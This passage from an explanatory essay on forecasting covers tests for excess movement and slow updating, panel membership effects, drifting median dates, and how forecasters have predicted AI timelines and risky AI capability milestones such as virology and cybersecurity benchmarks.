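Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 units if the last forecast is 60% and loses 0.08 if it is 30%. If everybody repeats the same number, the forecast never moves and nobody earns anything, so agreeing on a number without doing research earns less than honest forecasting.

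The last forecaster has seen everyone else's answers, so the final forecast should contain the most information. An early forecaster may still want to mislead the last one, for example by overstating their certainty. The scheme reduces this temptation by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee, so several people always add information between any scored forecast and the final one. Because the ending is random, no one can know that theirs is the final forecast.

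Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and receive clues that are independent given the outcome. Panelists who have all read the same report violate the last assumption. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also questions the assumption that everyone takes part exactly once, and suggests the scheme may be hard to run when anyone can join.

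A boom can still happen when repeating the current forecast earns nothing. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and enthusiastic forecasters raise the forecast from 50% to 60% and finally to 70%. The person who moved it to 60% earns 0.06 units, but would have lost 0.10 on average in a market that pays by the outcome. Joining a rise is profitable if others will continue it, as when traders buy an asset to resell at a higher price. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments in the paper and call them the most important next step.

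### Measuring overreaction and underreaction

When questions do resolve, researchers can check whether a panel moves too far or not far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare each forecast's error with the revision that came before it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

They estimate a and b from many forecasts. If people use all the available information properly, b is zero, because a revision does not predict the remaining error. A positive b means people underreact, so that after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher than the revised forecast, while a negative b means they overreact.

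Suppose a is zero and a panel raises its inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If b is 0.5, inflation will average 3.5% after such revisions, so the panel should have raised its forecast further. If b is −0.5, inflation will average 2.5%, so the panel should have raised it less. The same test works for events. If a panel raises many forecasts from 30% to 50% and b is −0.5, only about 40% of those events will happen.

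Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of slow adjustment among professional forecasters and other groups. A panel's average can adjust slowly even if no one is stubborn. If news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4% but half the panel hasn't seen it yet, the average rises only to 3%. The revision and the remaining error are both one point, so b equals 1.

A panel's average forecast can underreact to news even when every member overreacts. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters of economic and financial variables typically overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted.

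Each member of a panel can give too much weight to their own information while the panel's average gives too little weight to all of it together. In a hypothetical large panel, every member starts with a forecast of 2% inflation. Each then receives a separate clue that is as reliable as their earlier information, so each should move halfway toward it. Instead, they all move 70% of the way. A member whose clue points to 5% moves to 4.1% instead of 3.5%. But if inflation is going to be 4%, the clues average 4%, and the panel's average rises only to 3.4%.

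A panel's median forecast may therefore rise for weeks because it is still catching up with information the panelists already had, so the rise need not be the start of a boom. The result applies when panelists have different information. If they all overreact to the same report, the average forecast will also move too far.

Overreaction also depends on what people are forecasting. Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) asked people to forecast computer-generated series in a large randomised experiment. Participants put too much weight on the latest observation, especially when the series had little persistence (departures from its average faded quickly). They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

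This can be consistent with the finding by Anufriev and colleagues that participants extended price changes less when they forecast further ahead, because overreaction depends on the size of the correct response. If only a fifth of any departure from a series' usual level survives each period, a jump of 10 points should raise the forecast for the next period by 2 points and the forecast five periods ahead by almost nothing. Someone who raises those forecasts by 4 and 2 points has responded less at the longer horizon but overreacted more relative to the correct response. The same may be true of a striking news story about a treaty in 2035 if the story's effects will have faded by the end of next year.

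### What scored practice teaches

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a series of tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and most questions resolved within a year. The organisers graded the forecasts by Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

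Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a training course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's over four years. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the course worked, though the improvement was modest. Practice was also associated with better scores.

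Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how people in these tournaments revised their forecasts, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Training also led people to make smaller updates, which accounted for part of its benefit.

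Updating in small steps won't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. Those who did so were more accurate largely because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. A forecaster who starts at 10% when the evidence supports 60% needs one large update. Someone who copies a visible median every morning will make frequent, small updates without adding any information.

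### Why ten-year questions are different

Some habits that work on short questions are wrong for long ones, such as sharply lowering a forecast after each month without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within three months and thinks it is equally likely at any time. If a month passes without it, the forecast should fall to 21%. On a ten-year question that also starts at 30%, a month without the event should lower the forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points.

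Small biases also have longer to build up on long-range questions. A forecaster who raises an estimate by half a point a month without good reason will be 1.5 points too high when a three-month question resolves. Over ten years, the same drift could add 60 points unless something corrects it.

Few long-range forecasts have been scored for accuracy, and the results aren't very encouraging. From the 1980s onward, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from nearly 300 experts. Their accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. He and other researchers later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

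The second study shows that some long-range questions are predictable. But it covered things that rarely change, where a forecaster can score well by expecting the present to continue. It therefore gives little guidance on questions about sudden change, which are the most likely to attract a boom.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback as a basic obstacle to forecasting rare catastrophes. They argue that tournaments would be worthwhile even if they improved only those forecasts that look one to five years ahead. Organisers could still give more weight to people with good records on short-term questions, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open problem how far such methods extend to long-term questions.

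In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants forecast the chance of human extinction by 2100 and predicted what other participants would say. Their skill at predicting others was used as a substitute for the accuracy of their own forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who predicted others best were much less worried about extinction. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth by this measure put the risk at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts on the subject, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

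One possible reason is that people who understand other views have better judgement. Another is that people with unusual opinions overestimate how many others share them. That would make them poor at predicting the group's opinions, but it wouldn't mean they were wrong about extinction.

Organisers can also tie a distant question to one that resolves soon. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* illustrates one way to do this, called choice-matching, with fusion power. Forecasters say how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach some milestone by 2030. Part of their pay depends on the accuracy of their own 2030 forecast, and part on the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts of people who gave the same answer about 2100. Someone who doubts that fusion will succeed should want to be grouped with other doubters, because she expects them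 to be right about 2030.

The method uses a real outcome again, but it works only if forecasters see a strong link between the two questions. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about solar panels with one about reforestation, only 54% of the people they surveyed thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

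## How to tell excess movement from justified revision

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows an event's true probability. A forecast that rises from 20% to 45% and then falls to 5% may have been far too high at its peak, or it may have matched the evidence at each step.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. The test doesn't require knowing the true probability or the news.

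### The movement test

When a forecast changes from p to p′, its movement is the squared change, (p′ − p)². Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked by a simple identity:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already fixed when the news arrives, and p − p′ must average zero. If it didn't, the forecaster would expect to hold a higher or lower forecast tomorrow and should switch to it today. The right side therefore averages zero whatever kind of news may come, and adding up the steps gives

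expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

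Excess movement is the average amount, over many questions, by which a forecast's movement exceeds the fall in its uncertainty. A boom and bust adds to it because a forecast that returns to where it began has moved but is as uncertain as before.

### Why one path proves nothing

For the path from 20% to 45% to 5%, movement is 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225. Uncertainty falls by 0.1125, from 0.16 to 0.0475. The forecast has moved about twice as much as the fall in uncertainty would suggest.

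A perfectly rational forecaster can easily produce this path. Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance, and a preliminary vote will either kill it or raise its chance to 45%. If it survives, a summit is equally likely to leave the chance at 5% or 85%. The forecaster then follows one of three paths:

| Path | Chance of this path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 5/9 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | −0.1200 |
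| 20%, 45%, 5% | 2/9 | 0.2225 | 0.1125 | +0.1100 |
| 20%, 45%, 85% | 2/9 | 0.2225 | 0.0325 | +0.1900 |

The differences cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. Someone who looked only at treaties that survived the vote would find excess movement every time, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

A single question can fail the test only if its forecast swings wildly. In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit on total movement that a rational forecaster will exceed less than 5% of the time. For a question that starts at 20%, the limit is about 2.2, or fourteen changes of 40 points each. There is no lower limit. A forecast that rises slowly from 50% to 100% as a politician gets through each day without a gaffe has almost no movement by this measure, yet it is sensible if any gaffe would have sent it to zero.

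The test needs many questions to detect ordinary errors. In one simulation, forecasters treated every clue as 20% stronger than it was. The test detected this error 10% of the time with ten independent questions, 23% with thirty and 62% with a hundred. Three contracts on LK-99 would provide little more evidence than one, because they all responded to the same news.

Researchers also have to choose the questions without looking at the forecast charts, because a sample of famous collapses will show too much movement and a sample of deadlines that passed quietly will show too little.

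The test has trouble detecting slow booms because it squares each change. A forecast that jumps from 10% to 40% and back has a movement of 0.18, but one that rises and falls by the same amount one percentage point at a time has a movement of only 0.006. Taking readings monthly instead of daily makes a slow boom easier to detect. This is valid because the equality holds for any schedule of readings, as long as the dates aren't chosen to catch the peaks.

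The test is useful for long-horizon events because it can compare any two dates before the events resolve, whereas the regression of errors on revisions needs outcomes.

### What forecasts and prices show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 world events, made by 3,408 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. This seems to be a lasting habit, since people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.71 among those who forecast most often.

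Random error in reporting forecasts also creates movement, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain this result. A forecaster whose true belief was 50% would typically have to report a number about 13 percentage points too high or too low.

The 20% figure is good evidence that individuals' forecasts moved too much, but not that the group's median did, since individual errors can cancel out. It also doesn't identify which mistake the forecasters made. In simulations, forecasters who overreacted to each clue by 15% had 16% too much movement, and forecasters who gave slightly too little weight to what they already knew had almost as much.

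On the betting exchange Betfair, prices during sports matches had 4.6% too much movement. Removing very small trades reduced the excess to 1.2%. American football still had 16% too much movement, while basketball had slightly too little.

However, an average near zero can hide opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, split more than 20,000 Betfair matches by the time left to play. In all five sports, prices moved too much early on and generally too little near the end. The early excess was roughly equivalent to a price rising 3 points and falling back in each twenty-fourth of a match. Forecasts of the US stock market implied by option prices showed the same pattern, moving too much until about two weeks before the options expired.

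Their explanation is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Early in a match, a single play is usually weak evidence of who will win. The researchers tested this directly by giving 500 people clues of different strengths in a card experiment. People treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were. Their estimates were about right when a clue should have moved them from 50% to 64%, but they didn't move far enough after stronger clues.

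Forecasts of distant events, such as a treaty in 2035, may be especially prone to excess movement because most of the news about them is weak evidence. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't learn much about a question that stays open for ten years from matches that last a few hours or from the options, which last at most months.

The test can also detect errors that have nothing to do with crowds. The baseball website FanGraphs uses an algorithm to calculate each team's chance of winning, based on similar situations in past games. Its forecasts had about 7% too little movement. One possible reason is that baseball had changed slightly since those games, which made them a less accurate guide to current ones.

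Total movement alone can't distinguish excess movement from justified revision, because harder questions produce more movement and larger errors even if everyone updates correctly. A sound forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 and an expected squared error of 0.25, while both are below 0.05 for one that starts at 5%. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that questions with more total movement had less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.26, but differences in difficulty could produce this pattern even if updating didn't make the forecasts worse.

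### Whether past changes predict later ones

If forecasters use all the available information, last month's revision should not help predict this month's. Forecasters are probably adjusting too slowly if a rise tends to be followed by another rise, and may be overreacting if it tends to be followed by a fall.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by further revisions in the same direction. This is strong evidence that those forecasts adjusted slowly, though some of the tests may have overlapped.

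Election markets seem to have the opposite problem. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) describes Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang's study of more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. Prices in the national presidential markets often reversed quickly. They suggest that traders overreacted to news and then corrected themselves, or that some were taking profits.

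DL News reports that daily price changes were negatively correlated in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets. If that figure includes every correlation below zero, it is weak evidence, because about half of the markets would have a negative correlation by chance.

Prices can also reverse when nobody changes their mind. If the best offer to buy a contract is 29 cents and the best offer to sell is 31, the last traded price will bounce between the two. This looks like overreaction and adds to measured movement. Using the midpoint between the offers avoids most of the problem.

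Larger reversals are more informative, but it still takes many to show a pattern. In *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Tsang and Yang (2026) compared Polymarket's response to several events in the same campaign. The price change after the presidential debate partly reversed, but the change after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump was more lasting. Traders may have overreacted to the debate, or later news may have justified the reversal.

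Justified revisions can look like slow adjustment when a question has a deadline. For example, a forecast of whether a head of state will die this year should fall slightly in most months. Rare jumps to 100% balance these small falls, so the check works only if the sample includes questions where the event happened. Individual series are often short, and *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows that pooling them across events makes the test more powerful.

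### Whether probabilities for different deadlines fit together

Forecasters often give probabilities for the same event by several dates. A treaty signed by 2030 has also been signed by 2035, so the probability for 2035 can't be lower than the probability for 2030. The difference is the chance that the treaty is signed from 2031 to 2035.

Suppose a panel puts the chance of a treaty at 20% by the end of 2030 and 40% by the end of 2035. These forecasts imply a 25% chance of a treaty in the later five years if there is none by the end of 2030 (20 points out of the remaining 80). After a hopeful news story, the panel raises the 2030 figure to 38% and the 2035 figure to 42%. That implied chance is now about 6% (4 points out of the remaining 62).

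This could make sense if the story was about a summit that would settle the matter for good. Otherwise, the panel probably overreacted on the question in the news and neglected the other. The deadline check can reveal this from one day's forecasts for a single event, which the movement test can't. But it doesn't show which of the two forecasts is wrong, and it misses a boom that raises all the forecasts consistently.

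In a prediction market, traders can profit when prices outright contradict each other. If "yes" costs 45 cents for a 2030 deadline and 40 cents for a 2035 deadline, a trader can buy "no" for 2030 and "yes" for 2035 for a total of 95 cents. At least one of these contracts will pay $1 by the end of 2030, and both will pay if the treaty comes between the two deadlines.

At the end of 2026, however, a guaranteed 5% return over four years may not cover the cost of tying up the money, so even this contradiction could persist unless traders see a good chance of being paid twice. Smaller mismatches in market prices may not reflect anyone's beliefs.

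Researchers can check other related contracts in the same way. In the 2024 election, according to Good Authority, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to $1 on 62 of the last 65 days. Small gaps are expected when trading has costs, but they limit how much anyone should read into a move of a point or two.

### Whether the same people are still forecasting

A panel's median forecast can show a boom and bust when members leave and join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five members put the chance of a treaty at 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 60%, so the median is 20%. If the two most sceptical members leave, the median of the remaining three is 50%. If two new sceptics then join with forecasts of 10% and 12%, the median returns to 20%.

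The membership of real panels changes enough for this to matter. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which surveys US economists. An average of 34 people gave inflation forecasts each quarter between 1992 and 2006, but about nine of them were missing a year later and about ten others had taken their place. Members who expected high inflation in one survey also tended to expect it in others.

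In early 2008, the survey's organisers announced that forecasters had cut their estimate of growth for the current quarter from 2.2% to 0.7%. Eight of the 50 participants had not answered the previous survey, and six people who had answered it did not take part this time. The economy was weakening, so much of the fall probably came from forecasters revising their estimates, but the averages alone can't show how much.

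The remedy is to compare only people who answered both times. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters, or at least a fixed group. This becomes harder over long periods. The survey's staff found no one who had taken part in every quarter from early 1999 to mid-2004. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave, so a fixed group's revisions may not represent everyone's.

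A shift caused by new members may be justified, since they may know more than the people they replaced. But it shouldn't be described as forecasters responding to news. An organiser can avoid this confusion by publishing the fixed group's median next to the full panel's.

Newcomers influence a market in proportion to the money they bring. Exchanges that record who trades could check how much of a surge came from new accounts. Chen believed that much of the LK-99 surge did.

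### When the forecast is a date

Some panels forecast when an event will happen instead of whether it will happen by a deadline. Their median date is the one by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. This date can move later even when nobody has changed their view, so people may mistake repeated shifts for the collapse of an earlier boom.

Suppose an event has the same small chance, λ, of happening each day. The chance that it still hasn't happened after t days is very nearly e^(−λt). The median waiting time is the value of t that makes this one half:

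e^(−λt) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / λ

With a daily chance of 0.0274%, or roughly 10% a year, the median wait is 0.693/0.000274, or about 2,530 days. The median wait doesn't depend on the time already spent waiting, so the median date moves one day later for every day that passes without the event.

The table compares a forecaster who always believes in a 10% yearly rate with one who doubles it for a year and then goes back:

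| Forecast made in January | Rate stays at 10% | Rate goes 10%, 20%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | December 2032 | December 2032 |
| 2027 | December 2033 | June 2030 |
| 2028 | December 2034 | December 2034 |

Both forecasters end up with a date two years later than their first. Only the second forecaster's dates show a boom-and-bust pattern, and even then the evidence may have justified the doubling. To remove the effect of waiting, one can divide ln 2 by the time left until the median date and check whether the resulting rate has changed.

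By this measure, a forecaster who keeps the same median date as time passes is predicting faster progress. If the first forecaster still said December 2032 in January 2029, the remaining wait would be under four years, and the implied rate would have risen from 10% to almost 18% a year.

Comparing a forecast with a median date that moves one day later per day is right only if the event's chance is constant over time. If the event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely at any time, the median date moves only half a day later per day. If the forecaster isn't sure of the rate, it moves faster, because each year without the event is evidence that the rate is low. Someone who thinks yearly rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely starts with a median wait of 6.4 years. After three years without the event, their median date has moved about 4.2 years later.

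The movement test doesn't work directly on dates because they have no fixed bounds. Probabilities have to stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how much a rational forecaster can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some such limit, any sequence of average forecasts, however erratic, could be likely for a rational forecaster. A panel that forecasts dates should therefore also give probabilities for a few fixed deadlines, so that others can test whether those probabilities moved too much.

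## Forecasts of risky AI capabilities

Several groups of forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do dangerous things, such as helping an amateur make a virus or breaking into a company's network unaided. It is hard to agree on what counts as dangerous, so they usually forecast a capability milestone, a stated level of performance that somebody can check. One milestone is a language model matching a team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems.

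In a boom, forecasters would come to expect a milestone much sooner than the evidence supports, and in a bust they would return to later dates. One long-running forecast roughly followed this pattern in 2025, though the shifts were small. When forecasting how AI systems will do on tests, forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake, expecting the systems to need years longer than they did.

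### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is open to anyone, and its forecasters mostly compete for points and rankings. In January 2020, a user named Anthony posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. About 1,800 people had answered it by July 2026. "Weakly general" means a single system can pass several unrelated tests, including playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The question can stay open until 2200.

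The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Some of its questions resolve on test results, but its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) resolves on the panel's own opinion. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. To answer well, a panelist has to predict what other panelists will think, as under reciprocal scoring.

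The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not must be later.

The AI Futures Project, a much smaller group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have forecasts on record going back years. Their reputations depend partly on these forecasts. Newspapers cover their changes of mind, sometimes inaccurately, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

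Traders on Manifold bet play money on many of the same milestones. Using real money wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, because traders are less willing to correct small pricing errors when their money would be tied up for years until the contract resolves.

### A date that slipped

The median date on the Metaculus question has moved both earlier and later since early 2025. The last column gives the number of days from each reading to the median date.

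| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 971 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 653 days |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 596 days |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 717 days |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 759 days |

Between the end of August 2025 and July 2026, a period of 329 days, the forecast date moved 492 days later. If the event's daily chance had stayed constant, the date would have moved one day later for each day that passed. Forecasters seem to have lost confidence mainly in the first two months, when the date moved 181 days. Over the remaining 269 days it moved 311 days, only a little more than a constant chance would explain.

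The starting point also matters, because August 2025 was the lowest of these readings. Measured from February 2025, the forecast date moved only 307 days later in 519 days, so the expected wait shortened. Assuming a constant daily chance, the waits correspond to a 41% chance of weakly general AI within two years in February 2025, 57% in August and 49% in July 2026, a modest rise followed by a modest, partial fall.

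When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median date was 18 October 2025, which has already passed. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later.

### Why AI Futures moved the other way

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a more demanding kind of AGI, at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are their median dates. The April 2026 entries are approximate because they said only that their medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

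| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Their dates got later in the second half of 2025, as the Metaculus median did. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, and they moved them slightly earlier again in AI Futures Project's summer update. The two pools appear to disagree because of these changes. The table has no Metaculus reading between October 2025 and July 2026, so the Metaculus median may have followed a similar path for part of that time.

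The evidence behind the April change was mostly about programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes at a given success rate. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new results led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That revision depends more on his judgement than the change in doubling time, which rests on measurements.

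Better programming does little to settle the Metaculus question, because someone also has to show that one system meets all of its requirements. AI developers have little commercial reason to test their models on the game Montezuma's Revenge, and a trader in the Manifold market bet "no" partly because of that game. Forecasters could therefore expect faster progress and still move their forecast dates later.

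A second Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system, supports this explanation. It sets stricter tests, including one that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* describes as a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine. In February 2025, Metaculus gave a median of 31 July 2032. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gave September 2032, and in July 2026 the median was October 2032. The date hardly moved in 17 months, so the wait fell from 7.4 years to 6.2. If the site's forecasters had generally lost confidence in AI progress, this date should have slipped too.

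Changes in membership probably explain less. AI Futures' series follow the same two people. On Metaculus, the number of forecasters rose from 1,674 to about 1,800 between August 2025 and July 2026. If everyone counted equally and every newcomer ruled out the event for the next decade, the median would have moved to roughly the old 54th percentile. Judging by the dates by which Metaculus forecasters gave the event 50% and 75% chances, that would have delayed the median date by less than six months, while the actual delay was 16 months. Newcomers and active members could have had more influence if recent forecasts carried more weight.

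The pools now also forecast different things. Since the summer of 2026, AI Futures has based its dates on the assumption that developers go as fast as technically feasible, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for laws, accidents and voluntary pauses. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the questions' rules, and from new evidence that mattered more to one question than to the other.

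### Milestones that arrived early

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when models would reach certain milestones. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

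According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, higher than 94% of expert virologists, and that the best score had risen more than fourfold since November 2022.

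The forecast was wrong by more than five years on a milestone that the experts thought would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Part of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists. The researchers tested the teams of virologists after the survey, so forecasters had to guess how well the teams would do as well as how fast AI would improve.

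Another survey, run by AI Digest, asked 421 people to predict the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results:

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
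| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Models gained 47 points on Cybench, the closest thing in the survey to a cyber milestone, but forecasters had expected a gain of only 27. In their written reasons, some did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing a score that might look alarming. These forecasters generally expected fast progress, and half thought that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans would arrive by 2030.

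The institute's 2026 panel made a similar error about METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

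An increase in the time horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. If the horizon had doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, it would have reached 6.4 hours. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave only a 5% chance to a doubling time longer than seven months, although the question probably used a different success rate.

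The experts also expected much slower progress later, with a median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would require only one doubling every two and a half to three years. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would pass eight hours early in 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the two medians come from different questions, and the panelists may not have checked that their answers to both were consistent.

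### Is this underreaction?

To show that forecasters underreact to news, researchers need a series of forecasts of the same outcome. A single forecast that turns out too late isn't enough, because the forecaster may have started with the wrong date and then responded correctly to everything that happened.

Few such series have resolved, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review of an earlier contest, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on tests, although they overestimated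 the growth of computing power and of the number of publications.

The Forecasting Research Institute has warned about its more recent forecasts too. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are far from independent: a single burst of AI progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on one of the four tests above and too high on another. There is decent evidence that experts and superforecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and weaker evidence that they update their forecasts too slowly when they learn something new.

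Some panelists have raised their forecasts. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance where 8 means the technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, changes in membership can't explain the rise. It was also gradual, with 74% of participants ending within one point of their first answer.

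### Where forecasters expected too much

The best-documented overestimate of a risky capability concerned AI's ability to help people with work in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

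Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
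| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five novices succeeded without language models and four with them, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about models released since then. Still, a 27% success rate in the group with language models would have meant about 21 successful novices instead of four.

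The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the differences between groups of forecasters are too uncertain to rely on.

Forecasters have erred in both directions on the practical effects of AI, so the pattern of underestimating test scores and overestimating practical effects doesn't always hold. People in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

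### What a boom and bust would look like

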